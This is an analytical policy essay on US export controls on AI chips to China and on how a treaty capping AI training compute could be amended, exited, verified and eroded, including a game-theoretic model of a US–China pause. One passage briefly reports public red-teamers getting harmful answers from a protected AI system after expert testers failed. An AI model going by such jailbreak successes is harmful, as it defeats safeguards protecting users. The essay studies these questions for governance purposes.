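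Nvidia then designed the H20, which had a TPP of about 2,370, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its density. It also had very fast memory, which helps when running a finished model. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 would need a licence too. Up to this point, the government had tightened the controls each time a company found a way to stay within the limit while defeating its purpose.

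### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration published country caps on chip purchases in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen close allies could buy unlimited chips, and China and other countries under a US arms embargo could buy none. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains the limits for the remaining countries.

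Each of these middle countries could import chips equal to 49,901 H100s in total through 2027. Orders of up to 1,699 H100s did not count toward this cap, and a company that met strict security rules could acquire up to about 320,000 by the end of 2027. The aim was to keep these countries at least a generation behind the frontier, which the rule set at 10^26 FLOP.

The cap alone would not have done that, because a country that put all 49,901 chips into one training run and ran them at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 59 days. The rule depended just as much on its security requirements and controls on where developers could train large models.

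CSIS says the allowance would cover only about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, or 13,000 of the newer GB300s. It describes the cap as shrinking, but the total performance allowed stays the same. The cap becomes a stricter means of preserving a lead because the largest data centres keep growing, but passive erosion makes it a looser limit on capability.

On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule's main requirements were due to take effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was withdrawing the rule, so companies never had to comply. The bureau argued that the rule would have held back American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Nvidia had spoken out against the rule, and Kharon, a research firm, noted that the bureau's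 reasons matched the industry's criticisms. But some of these countries, such as Poland, had their own reasons to object.

The withdrawal also led exporters to ask whether Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence for advanced chips, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The subsidiaries had needed one since November 2023, but the Diffusion Rule had moved that requirement to a different part of the regulations, and the government was no longer enforcing the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, believed that Chinese subsidiaries had been buying Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences, "very likely at scale", GMA News reported. On 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance that the requirement had applied all along, Quartz (2026) reported. If McGuire is right, the requirement had little effect for up to a year, although nobody had decided to loosen it.

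### The H20 and the H200

In July 2025, three months after restricting Nvidia's H20 chip, the Trump administration said it would license sales again. The next month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*.

In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, a chip with six to seven times the H20's TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still needed a licence, but officials would now judge each application for a chip with a TPP below 21,000 on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, so the bureau seems to have chosen the limit to fit chips already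 on sale.

The rule required an independent American laboratory to test the chips and buyers to screen their users, and exports could not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped for use in the United States. This limit rises automatically, since every two chips Nvidia sells at home allow it to sell one more to China.

The government also stood to gain money from each sale, which gave it a reason to approve exports that had nothing to do with risk. Chips entering the United States for testing faced a 25% tariff, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of this generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. If the tariff applied to all of those sales, the government collected about $600 million.

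### Why the chip limits loosened

Company lobbying is the simplest explanation for the looser export limits, though it seems to have worked only when officials were already inclined to agree. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, spent months arguing for sales to China and had a close relationship with Trump. The withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule and the H200 decision both gave him much of what he wanted. But The Straits Times reports in *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* that Nvidia also asked to sell its more advanced Blackwell chips, and the administration never agreed.

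The second account is that China gained leverage from its control of rare earths, metals needed for powerful magnets in cars, aircraft and electronics. It restricted exports of several in April 2025, and American manufacturers soon ran short. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Reuters in July that the H20 decision was part of a trade deal covering magnets. His remark is unusually direct evidence for this account, though officials have reasons to present a concession as a clever trade.

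The same thing happened more openly that autumn. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already on its lists. In October China announced much wider controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi Jinping met at the end of that month, each government suspended its new measures for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025) put the US suspension into effect.

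Chinese leverage explains the H200 decision less well. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) reports that Trump said he had reached an agreement with Xi to allow the sales, but Beijing did not act as if it had fought for them. It told some companies that it would approve purchases only in special circumstances, and encouraged them to use Chinese chips. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) cites Reuters reporting that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China. That figure looks high, since quarterly sales of $2.4 billion at around $25,000 per chip amount to fewer than 100,000 chips, but the reports agree that Beijing held imports back.

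Administration officials gave a third explanation, that selling somewhat older chips would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said the sales would strengthen American technology and that controls should evolve as technology changed. The Biden administration had wanted much the same thing from the Diffusion Rule. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued that the world's AI should run "on American rails". The two administrations drew opposite conclusions from this shared aim, so it can't explain the change by itself.

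In Fearon's terms, the argument for selling is that the concession weakens the side that receives it, because a country that depends on imported chips has a worse disagreement outcome. Critics, including a group of Democratic senators, argued that more computing power would instead strengthen China's military and economy. Beijing's limits on imports suggest it took the risk of dependence seriously. They also undermine the American policy, because China may avoid dependence by buying only as many chips as it needs while it builds its own industry.

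Trade bargaining therefore best explains the H20 decision and the suspension of the ownership rule, while lobbying and a changed view of policy probably explain most of the H200 decision. New evidence about the risks of Chinese AI was not central to any of the three.

### Tighter controls in November 2026

The Commerce Department tightened controls again on 16 November 2026 with a rule on renting American chips through data centres outside China, which existing controls on shipments did not cover. As Stan explains in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026), suppliers now need a licence for any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). They also need one to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is headquartered in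 the United States and files monthly reports. The rule also formally repealed the Diffusion Rule, which the government had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

Twelve million units is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, these chips could train a model with about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. The limit applies to one data centre or a group of linked ones, so a company could still rent just under the limit at each of several unconnected sites.

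Members of Congress had wanted such a rule for some time, and the House had passed a bill on remote access. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Nvidia had lobbied against it. Four days before the rule came out, Huang resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies this. Ryan Fedasiuk, an expert interviewed in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, thought the affair greatly affected the government's willingness to act.

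Outsiders had documented the route around the old controls before the government tightened them. Fedasiuk cites a White House statement that the Chinese company Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on servers in Thailand. This evidence supported tighter controls, but the government did not act until the chief advocate of looser rules had lost his position. The EU's deficit rules likewise changed when the two largest countries needed them to.

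A day later, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but gave no reason. Trump meanwhile suggested that China might get Blackwell chips in two or three years, when they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. A rule that restricts only the newest chips would loosen over time without being changed. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that the performance of AI hardware doubles every 1.9 years, and the performance China could buy would double at the same pace.

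### What the United States and China have agreed

No binding agreement between states caps training compute. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, contains no compute threshold. The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about capping compute.

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. They also agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Neither measure limits what anyone may build. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

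The incident channel may still need a threshold. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. This threshold would only trigger information sharing, but it would give Washington and Beijing practice at defining a number or category together and deciding when to revise it.

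Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish minimum guardrails but did not agree on a definition of superintelligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Biden and Xi had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. A promise to involve humans is the kind of principle Schelling thought easier to defend than a quantity, but it is also much harder to verify.

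Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it contains promises of internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but no compute cap. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". Five days after the signing, he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", Gizmodo reported.

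The companies made their promises under the accord to the president, which makes him a counterparty of sorts. But the accord gives him little to hold them to, and the government has its own reasons to want fast progress. If a company later asked for weaker terms, the two sides might agree easily, with nobody in the negotiation to object on the public's behalf.

### Pressure without a renegotiated cap

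Most of these cases fail the first of the five questions because the limits came from laws or unilateral controls rather than agreements. European companies had not agreed to the 10^25 threshold, and China had not agreed to the chip controls. Trump revoked Biden's order without anyone else's consent. The RAISE Act changed before it took effect, so the bargaining over it was part of writing the law.

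The strength of the party seeking change also varied. Companies could threaten to fund a legislator's opponent, but they could not overrule a governor. China's control of rare earths gave it much more influence over American policy than its weakness in advanced chips would suggest. On the third and fourth questions, the chip controls look like the repeated-demand pattern for a while. Within about six months, the United States restored H20 sales, suspended its ownership rule and then allowed the H200. After that it refused Blackwell sales and closed the route through foreign data centres. China had also openly asked for less than the pattern requires, and it took only part of what it was offered.

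The exchange over rare earths comes closest to a bargain that the parties can reopen. Each government is holding back a measure that would hurt the other, but neither has given its measure up. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that in September 2026 they extended their trade truce by only two months, from November to January 2027. Each new deadline lets either side ask for more. China still had not restored rare-earth shipments to the level Washington wanted, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November rule.

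## Rules for changing a limit

A treaty capping training compute would need rules on who can change the cap and when, and on how a party can leave. Those rules would determine how hard it is for a strong party to win each concession.

No such treaty exists, but two published drafts contain full sets of rules. Scher and colleagues proposed one in 2025. The other, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. All of these writers have ties to MIRI.

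### Two drafts with the same numbers

Both drafts would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10^23 FLOP. Developers would have to report any run above 10^22 FLOP before starting it. In both drafts, an international technical body could propose changes to these thresholds, but the councils that would make the final decision are very different.

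| | Proposed agreement (2025) | Annotated draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Council | The United States and China, which may add members | 15 members, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
| Changing a compute threshold | Either country can veto | Majority of the council |
| Exempting a type of training from the ban | Either country can veto | Two-thirds of the council |
| Amending the main text | Consensus of the council | Every party, or a council recommendation that no party rejects within 90 days |
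| Emergency change | Head of the technical body, for 30 days | The same |
| Review | Every three years | The same |
| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice, and the surrender or disabling of large chip clusters | The same |

### Vetoes and majorities

Scher and colleagues argue that their agreement would withstand short-term pressure to relax the thresholds, because the council can relax them only by consensus. This rule should block an open request for a higher cap. But it also lets any party veto a lower one, so a party that wanted more capable models could block cuts and wait for better algorithms to get more capability from the same compute. The veto therefore protects the original bargain only if the agreement's restrictions on algorithm research work.

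A two-member council also gives the other parties little protection. If the United States and China agreed to raise the cap as part of a trade deal, the other parties could attend the next review and recommend amendments, but they could not stop the change. Microsoft and OpenAI similarly loosened their compute cap by negotiating only with each other.

The draft treaty gives neither country a veto over thresholds. Ten of the 15 council members make a quorum, and a majority of those voting decides, so six votes could be enough to raise the cap. A strong state could therefore seek out the governments that are easiest to persuade, whereas under a unanimity rule it would have to persuade even the most reluctant one.

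The treaty also makes it harder to exempt one type of training than to raise the cap for everyone. With all 15 members voting, an exemption for medical models needs ten votes and a general increase needs eight. A government that failed to get its exemption could ask for the general increase instead. This looks like an oversight, and the drafters could fix it by requiring a two-thirds vote for both.

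Under a two-thirds rule, any six members could block a change, but no single member could. A strong party would need five allies to block a cut in the limit and nine to raise it. It might still find those allies, as France and Germany did when they needed votes against the EU's deficit procedure.

Amendments to the treaty's main text are harder to pass, since a single objection defeats them. But when the council recommends an amendment, silence for 90 days counts as consent. A strong state would then only have to persuade weaker ones to stay silent, which is easier to ask of a dependent government than a public vote in favour.

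Treaties that are very hard to amend tend to keep their original text. Governments have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the Outer Space Treaty. They adapt the first through conferences every five years, and have negotiated new treaties rather than amend the second when new problems came up. A limit stated in FLOP goes out of date much sooner than a ban on putting nuclear weapons in orbit, which can last decades without revision.

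### A technical body that adjusts the details

The Chemical Weapons Convention has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments, and both AI drafts take the same approach. This lets experts respond to new training methods without renegotiating the whole treaty, but it also lets a strong party apply pressure less visibly.

Both drafts, for example, count reinforcement learning as training. If a developer spends half its compute on reinforcement learning and the technical body stops counting it, the developer can double its total compute under an unchanged cap of 10^24 FLOP. The definitions also leave open whether rounds of post-training on the same model count together. If they don't, a developer could run ten rounds of 0.9 × 10^23 FLOP each and use nine times the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP without breaking it.

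The technical body's independence depends on who pays for it and who appoints its head. In the proposed agreement, the council's members provide the regular budget and must agree on it, so either the United States or China could block the body's funding. The draft treaty spreads the cost among all parties and requires two-thirds of the council to appoint or remove the head. These rules make it harder for a single government to punish the body for an unwelcome decision.

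Both drafts let the head of the technical body change a threshold at once if "inaction poses a security risk". This wording permits increases as well as cuts, though the drafters presumably had cuts in mind. A government could claim that a country outside the treaty was about to overtake its members, and that keeping the cap was therefore a security risk. The order would lapse after 30 days, but in that time 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed could train a model with about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, and the model would still exist afterward. Limiting the emergency power to cuts would prevent this.

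### Making cuts easier than increases

Voting rules can also require different majorities for raising and lowering a limit. Suppose a 15-member council needed eight votes to lower a cap and twelve to raise it. Four cautious governments could then block an increase, while blocking a cut would take eight. A strong party could no longer benefit from passive erosion just by refusing to negotiate.

Council members who know that they can't easily reverse a cut to the limit will hesitate to vote for one, even when there is good evidence for it. They might be more willing if the cut lapsed after two years unless the council renewed it. But a strong party would then need only eight votes to block renewal and would have two years to gather them.

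Justified increases would also be harder to pass. Even if new safety methods made larger models much less dangerous, four governments could block a higher cap because the old one suited their industries.

### A 25% increase every year

Suppose an agreement caps compute at 10^24 FLOP and, as a safeguard, requires every party's consent for any increase above 30%. If a strong party asks for and gets a 25% increase every year, the cap after five years is about 3.05 times its original level (1.25^5). The safeguard never applies if each increase is measured from the current cap, but it applies in the second year if increases are measured from the original cap, because the second increase would bring the total to about 56%.

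If the agreement compares each cap with the previous year's, the party can raise the cap by 25% every year indefinitely without triggering the safeguard. The cap would pass ten times its original level in the eleventh year.

If the agreement compares each proposed cap with the original, the first increase is allowed but the second is not, because it would raise the cap to 56% above the original. Any party can then insist that the cap stay at 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP. Experiments disagree on whether people tend to overlook small steps, but this rule works either way.

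The parties could instead set the cap by a formula that divides the original figure by the measured gain in efficiency since they signed. If efficiency improved threefold a year, the cap would fall to a third of its previous level each year, and a party asking for an increase would be doing so when the agreed rule required a cut.

| Year | Cap requested (FLOP) | Increase over previous year | Increase over original | Cap under the formula (FLOP) | Requested cap as a multiple of the formula's |
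|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 × 10^24 | 25% | 25% | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1.56 × 10^24 | 25% | 56% | 1.1 × 10^23 | 14 |
| 3 | 1.95 × 10^24 | 25% | 95% | 3.7 × 10^22 | 53 |
| 4 | 2.44 × 10^24 | 25% | 144% | 1.2 × 10^22 | 198 |
| 5 | 3.05 × 10^24 | 25% | 205% | 4.1 × 10^21 | 742 |

By the fifth year, a developer at the requested cap would have 742 times as much effective compute as the original agreement allowed. The party's increases account for a factor of 3.05 and better efficiency for a factor of 243. A test against the original figure would show only the increases, not the much larger effect of efficiency.

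After five years, the formula would ban training above 4.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s could do that much training in about three days, and that those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have to find very small clusters, which the drafts don't require owners to declare.

Under the formula, the parties would also argue about the estimate of efficiency instead of the cap. If they used the estimate of 1.6× a year, the cap after five years would be 9.5 × 10^22 FLOP. At 10× a year it would be 10^19 FLOP, almost 10,000 times lower. A party that wanted a higher cap would therefore have a strong reason to argue for the 1.6× estimate. The parties could reduce this problem by choosing the method and the people who apply it before anyone knows the results. They would then be defending a principle, like the union in Schelling's example that insists on a cost-of-living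 formula.

A formula based only on efficiency would never raise the cap. If researchers showed that larger models had become safe, the parties would need another way to act on that evidence.

A renegotiated treaty could undo all of these tests by setting a new baseline. If the parties replaced their agreement in the sixth year and called 3.05 × 10^24 FLOP the original cap, the first 25% increase would again look modest. The new treaty would have to keep the old starting figure on record to make the comparison meaningful.

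### Expiry dates and conditions for relaxing a limit

The parties could also decide in advance what would justify a higher limit. Finke compares seven ways to do this, using four criteria:

- Accuracy: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- Verifiability: whether everyone can tell that the parties have met it.
- Preservation of sovereignty: whether a state still has a plausible way out if its view of AI changes.
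- Precedent: whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He puts accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes governments would take the danger from AI about as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would probably care more about sovereignty.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
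|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for relaxing the limit | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that the parties set later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

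These grades are one researcher's judgements, and some are debatable. For instance, Finke gives the absence of incidents a medium grade for accuracy, but he warns that a good safety record under a limit may be weak evidence of what would happen without it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with advanced AI. It is the only condition with a high grade for accuracy, but it is hard to turn into a test. In Finke's example, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limit too soon.

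Finke also looked for precedents in treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, climate change and the ozone layer. None stated criteria that would end the whole treaty once the parties had met them. They mostly set out how one state could leave before the treaty had achieved its purpose. So a clause ending an AI limit once certain safety problems were solved would have no close model among them. The 1936 naval treaty, which he did not include, had conditions for raising its limits, but they depended on what other countries signed or built, which is much easier to recognise than progress in AI safety.

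A fixed expiry date is simple and familiar, but it gives developers time to prepare for the limit's end and gives lobbyists a date to organise around. It can also favour a party that wants no limit, because the limit ends unless every party agrees to renew it. If the old limit instead continues until the parties agree on a new one, the party seeking change has to persuade the others.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Giving the organisation time to learn is sensible, and the ozone treaties developed in a similar way. The first committed governments mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding cuts two years later. Finke would put the AI limit in place from the start because AI moves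 much faster. But under his plan, a strong party could make the limit expire by rejecting every proposed condition and refusing an extension.

The United States and Russia extended New START, their last treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, by five years shortly before it was due to expire. Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has expired.

### Leaving the agreement

Articles 54 and 56 of the Vienna Convention make it hard for a state to leave a treaty without the other parties' consent if the treaty has no exit clause. A state could hardly cite better algorithms as an unforeseen change of circumstances under Article 62, since the drafters of AI agreements already expect algorithms to improve. Helfer (2010) adds in *Exiting Custom* that a departing state must act in good faith and give reasonable notice.

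Most states prefer an explicit exit clause. Both AI drafts let a party leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Because each party makes that judgment for itself, the wording does little to restrain a powerful state. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under a nearly identical clause.

An exit clause may still help an agreement by persuading more states to join. According to *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020), a state is more willing to sign if it can leave when others do or when circumstances change. A long notice period also reassures each member that the others can't leave suddenly to exploit it. The paper attributes part of this argument to Koremenos and Nau's *Exit, No Exit* (2010). This is a theory about why states join, and it doesn't show how much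 difference a given notice period makes.

Finke suggests that members of an AI agreement give four months' notice before leaving. He wants them to be able to leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest large AI data centre so far took about four months to build, so he would not make members wait longer than that. Four months falls at the 28th percentile of notice periods in the 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed, so most required longer notice.

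Finke's estimate assumes a limit close to what one American data centre contributes to a leading training run, so it doesn't fit a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 1,000 H100s could reach in about a month. Those chips would cost roughly $30 million at the drafters' prices, and an outsider could install them much faster than it could build a giant data centre. By the same reasoning, the notice period for that cap would have to be even shorter.

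Both MIRI-linked drafts instead require twelve months' notice, during which the departing state must give up or disable every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal clauses they found in earlier treaties. The requirement would make leaving far less attractive, which would weaken any threat to leave. But a government that had decided to race for more powerful AI would be very unlikely to hand over its chips first. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its nuclear programme despite the sanctions that followed.

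A party can also use a notice period to negotiate. North Korea first gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then reversed its decision before the notice took effect, after talks with the United States. A strong party could likewise announce that it was leaving an AI agreement and spend the next twelve months demanding concessions in return for staying. The other parties would at least have time to judge whether it intended to leave and to prepare for its departure.

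Some treaties delay the effect of leaving in other ways. The Paris Agreement on climate change did not let members give notice of withdrawal during its first three years. The United States left soon after it could, rejoined, and then gave notice again. The Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws. An AI agreement could similarly keep a former member's existing data centres under inspection for several years, if that country still let inspectors in.

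### Publishing and explaining a change

A company can change its own safety thresholds without anyone else's vote. Under the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), however, the largest developers must follow their published safety frameworks and review them at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The law, as quoted by another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), also requires a developer that makes a "material modification" to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days".

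The developer can therefore loosen a threshold and, before justifying the change, release a model that the old threshold would have held back. It must publish the justification within 30 days of the change, but no regulator has to accept it. DLA Piper also points out that the law does not define "material modification". A company that loosened a numerical threshold by 25% a year might decide that no single change was large enough to count.

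A developer takes a greater risk by breaking its framework than by rewriting it, because the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from a developer that violates the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). A company that expects to cross one of its own thresholds therefore has a reason to change the text first. It could also reinterpret the text, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity safeguards, and argue that it had no modification to publish.

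The duty to explain changes is still useful because it creates a dated record, which researchers can use to check whether a company later cites the opposite reason when that suits it. The record would be more useful if each company also had to compare its new framework with its first one. For Anthropic, that comparison would cover only the short document it wrote to comply with the law, unless the state extended the duty to Anthropic's detailed voluntary policy.

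### Whether strict rules drive parties away

A government may refuse to sign an agreement that it can't later change, or may leave if the other parties reject its requests for changes. Finke warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little sovereignty. The other parties may therefore do better to accept some loosening. Raising a compute cap by 25% a year would about triple it in five years. If the agreement collapsed instead and the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be 3,125 times as large after five years. Even a steadily loosened cap would prevent much of that growth.

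This is a good reason not to fix a number permanently, but most of the rules above allow the number to change. A test against the original limit lets the parties approve a large increase if they do so openly and by the harder vote. A separate procedure for new evidence would let them raise the limit when larger models turn out to be safe. A state that still objects can use the exit clause, which makes it less risky to sign an agreement with strict amendment rules.

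Loose rules for changing a limit can also deter states from signing. In Tingley's experiment, players sometimes rejected generous offers when a stronger opponent was likely to demand more later. A small country might refuse to close its data centres if it expected the largest powers to raise their own limits later. The United States and China may want a treaty that only they can change, and no treaty would work without them. But every other government would then give up computing power in return for a limit that those two could remove.

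## Verification and penalties

Rules for changing a limit constrain only parties that would rather follow them than ignore them or leave the agreement. One government might stay on the council while secretly training models above the cap. Another might demand a higher cap at the review meeting and threaten to leave if the others refuse.

Inspectors can catch a government that secretly exceeds the agreed limits, and the fear of being caught may deter it. They can do very little about a government that openly demands looser limits, because it has nothing to hide. If the others refuse, that government has a reason to stay only if it does better under the existing deal than with no deal. Otherwise, even perfect monitoring won't keep it in. Monitoring still helps a little with open demands, because a government that gets a refusal can't then secretly take what it asked for.

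### Gan's model of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out how long two rival countries could sustain a pause in AI development when one is six months ahead of the other. Both stop making their models more capable but continue doing safety research and adding chips. Either could secretly resume capability work.

If the follower does so on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up with the leader's frozen models. This is longer than its six-month lag because, in Gan's calibration, 81% of its early progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of these remain to absorb as the gap closes. The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

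The gap in capability stays the same during the pause, but the window shrinks. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so by month 24 each country has 16 times as much as it started with. A secret programme that begins at that point catches up in only 5.74 months.

Inspections turn up evidence of a secret programme at an average rate of m findings a month. The chance of a finding within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−m × w). For the pause to hold, m has to meet two conditions:

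- **Deterrence:** m × w ≥ ln((T − R) / (C − R))
- **Participation:** m × k ≤ C − R

C is what a country gets if both pause, T is what it gets from a secret advance that the other side never answers, R is what it gets from an open race, and k is the cost to each country of one unit of monitoring. Under the first condition, a country can expect to do worse by cheating than by keeping to the pause. Under the second, monitoring costs a country no more than it gains from the pause.

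Gan sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2, R at 1.0 and k at 27. The first condition then requires m × w to be at least 0.383, and the second requires m to be at most 1.5 / 27, or 0.056. Both can hold only if the window, w, is at least 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
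|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.638 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.491 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.299 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.044 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.699 | No |

At month 24 the countries could still deter cheating, but paying for enough monitoring to do so would leave each worse off than in an open race, where each gets 1.0.

Changing one assumption at a time moves the date a long way.

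| Change | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never holds |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both sides. With cheaper monitoring, the model stops applying at month 31.8, when the follower no longer has time to catch up before the 36-month pause is scheduled to end.

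One of the proposals Gan wants to test is Plan A, from the nonprofit AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China pause for five years. None of the dates in the table comes close to that.

### How far to trust the dates

Gan chose the payoffs, and writes that "no evidence guides" two of the values behind them, how much countries value survival and how much they value strategic control. The follower's lag and catch-up time come from an AI Futures Project scenario, which also puts the chance of catastrophe in full-speed development at 75%. At that risk, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than restart the race in response to a secret advance, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The pause can then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little by cooperating that the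 pause fails almost at once.

The model also treats the moment when the follower overtakes the frozen leader as decisive. In Gan's calibration, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader resumes development when the pause ends and still reaches the most advanced level of AI first. The response window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is very valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

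Even when the pause "holds", inspectors at the minimum level of monitoring catch a secret advance in time in only about 32% of cases. This is enough to deter a country that weighs the average result, but a more reckless government might accept those odds. To cut that government's chance of cheating successfully to 10% at the start of the pause, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times the most they would pay for.

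The exact dates therefore deserve little weight. The direction is more convincing, because it depends only on chip stocks growing and the gain from cooperating staying fixed. Limiting the chips themselves would slow the loss of response time, since a cap on training runs alone lets chips pile up.

### When leverage grows during the pause

Gan's model covers secret advances and does not solve for what happens if a country openly asks for new terms, but its payoffs give a rough idea. At the start, the pause is worth 1.638 to each country and an open race is worth 1.0, so a country that walks out loses 0.638. By month 18 it loses only 0.044, so it could carry out, with almost no loss, a threat to leave that would have been a bluff in the first month.

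This happens to both countries equally, so it doesn't by itself favour either. But one country could add chips faster and come to expect more than half of the strategic control in a race, while the agreement still treats the two as equals. On Gan's figures, an open race is worth 2.4 × s − 0.2 to a country that expects a share s of that control. At the start of the pause, the country would need to expect a 77% share before it preferred to leave. That threshold falls to 62% at month 12 and 52% at month 18.

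A country that expects 60% would still rather stay in the pause at month 12. By month 18, it would get 1.24 from a race and 1.044 from the pause, so it can credibly threaten to leave and would need about 0.20 more to stay. Its rival would get only 0.76 from a race and would give up as much as 0.28 to avoid one. If monitoring stays at the same level and the parties can transfer value without loss, they should agree on a concession between those two amounts, and the pause would continue on looser or less equal terms.

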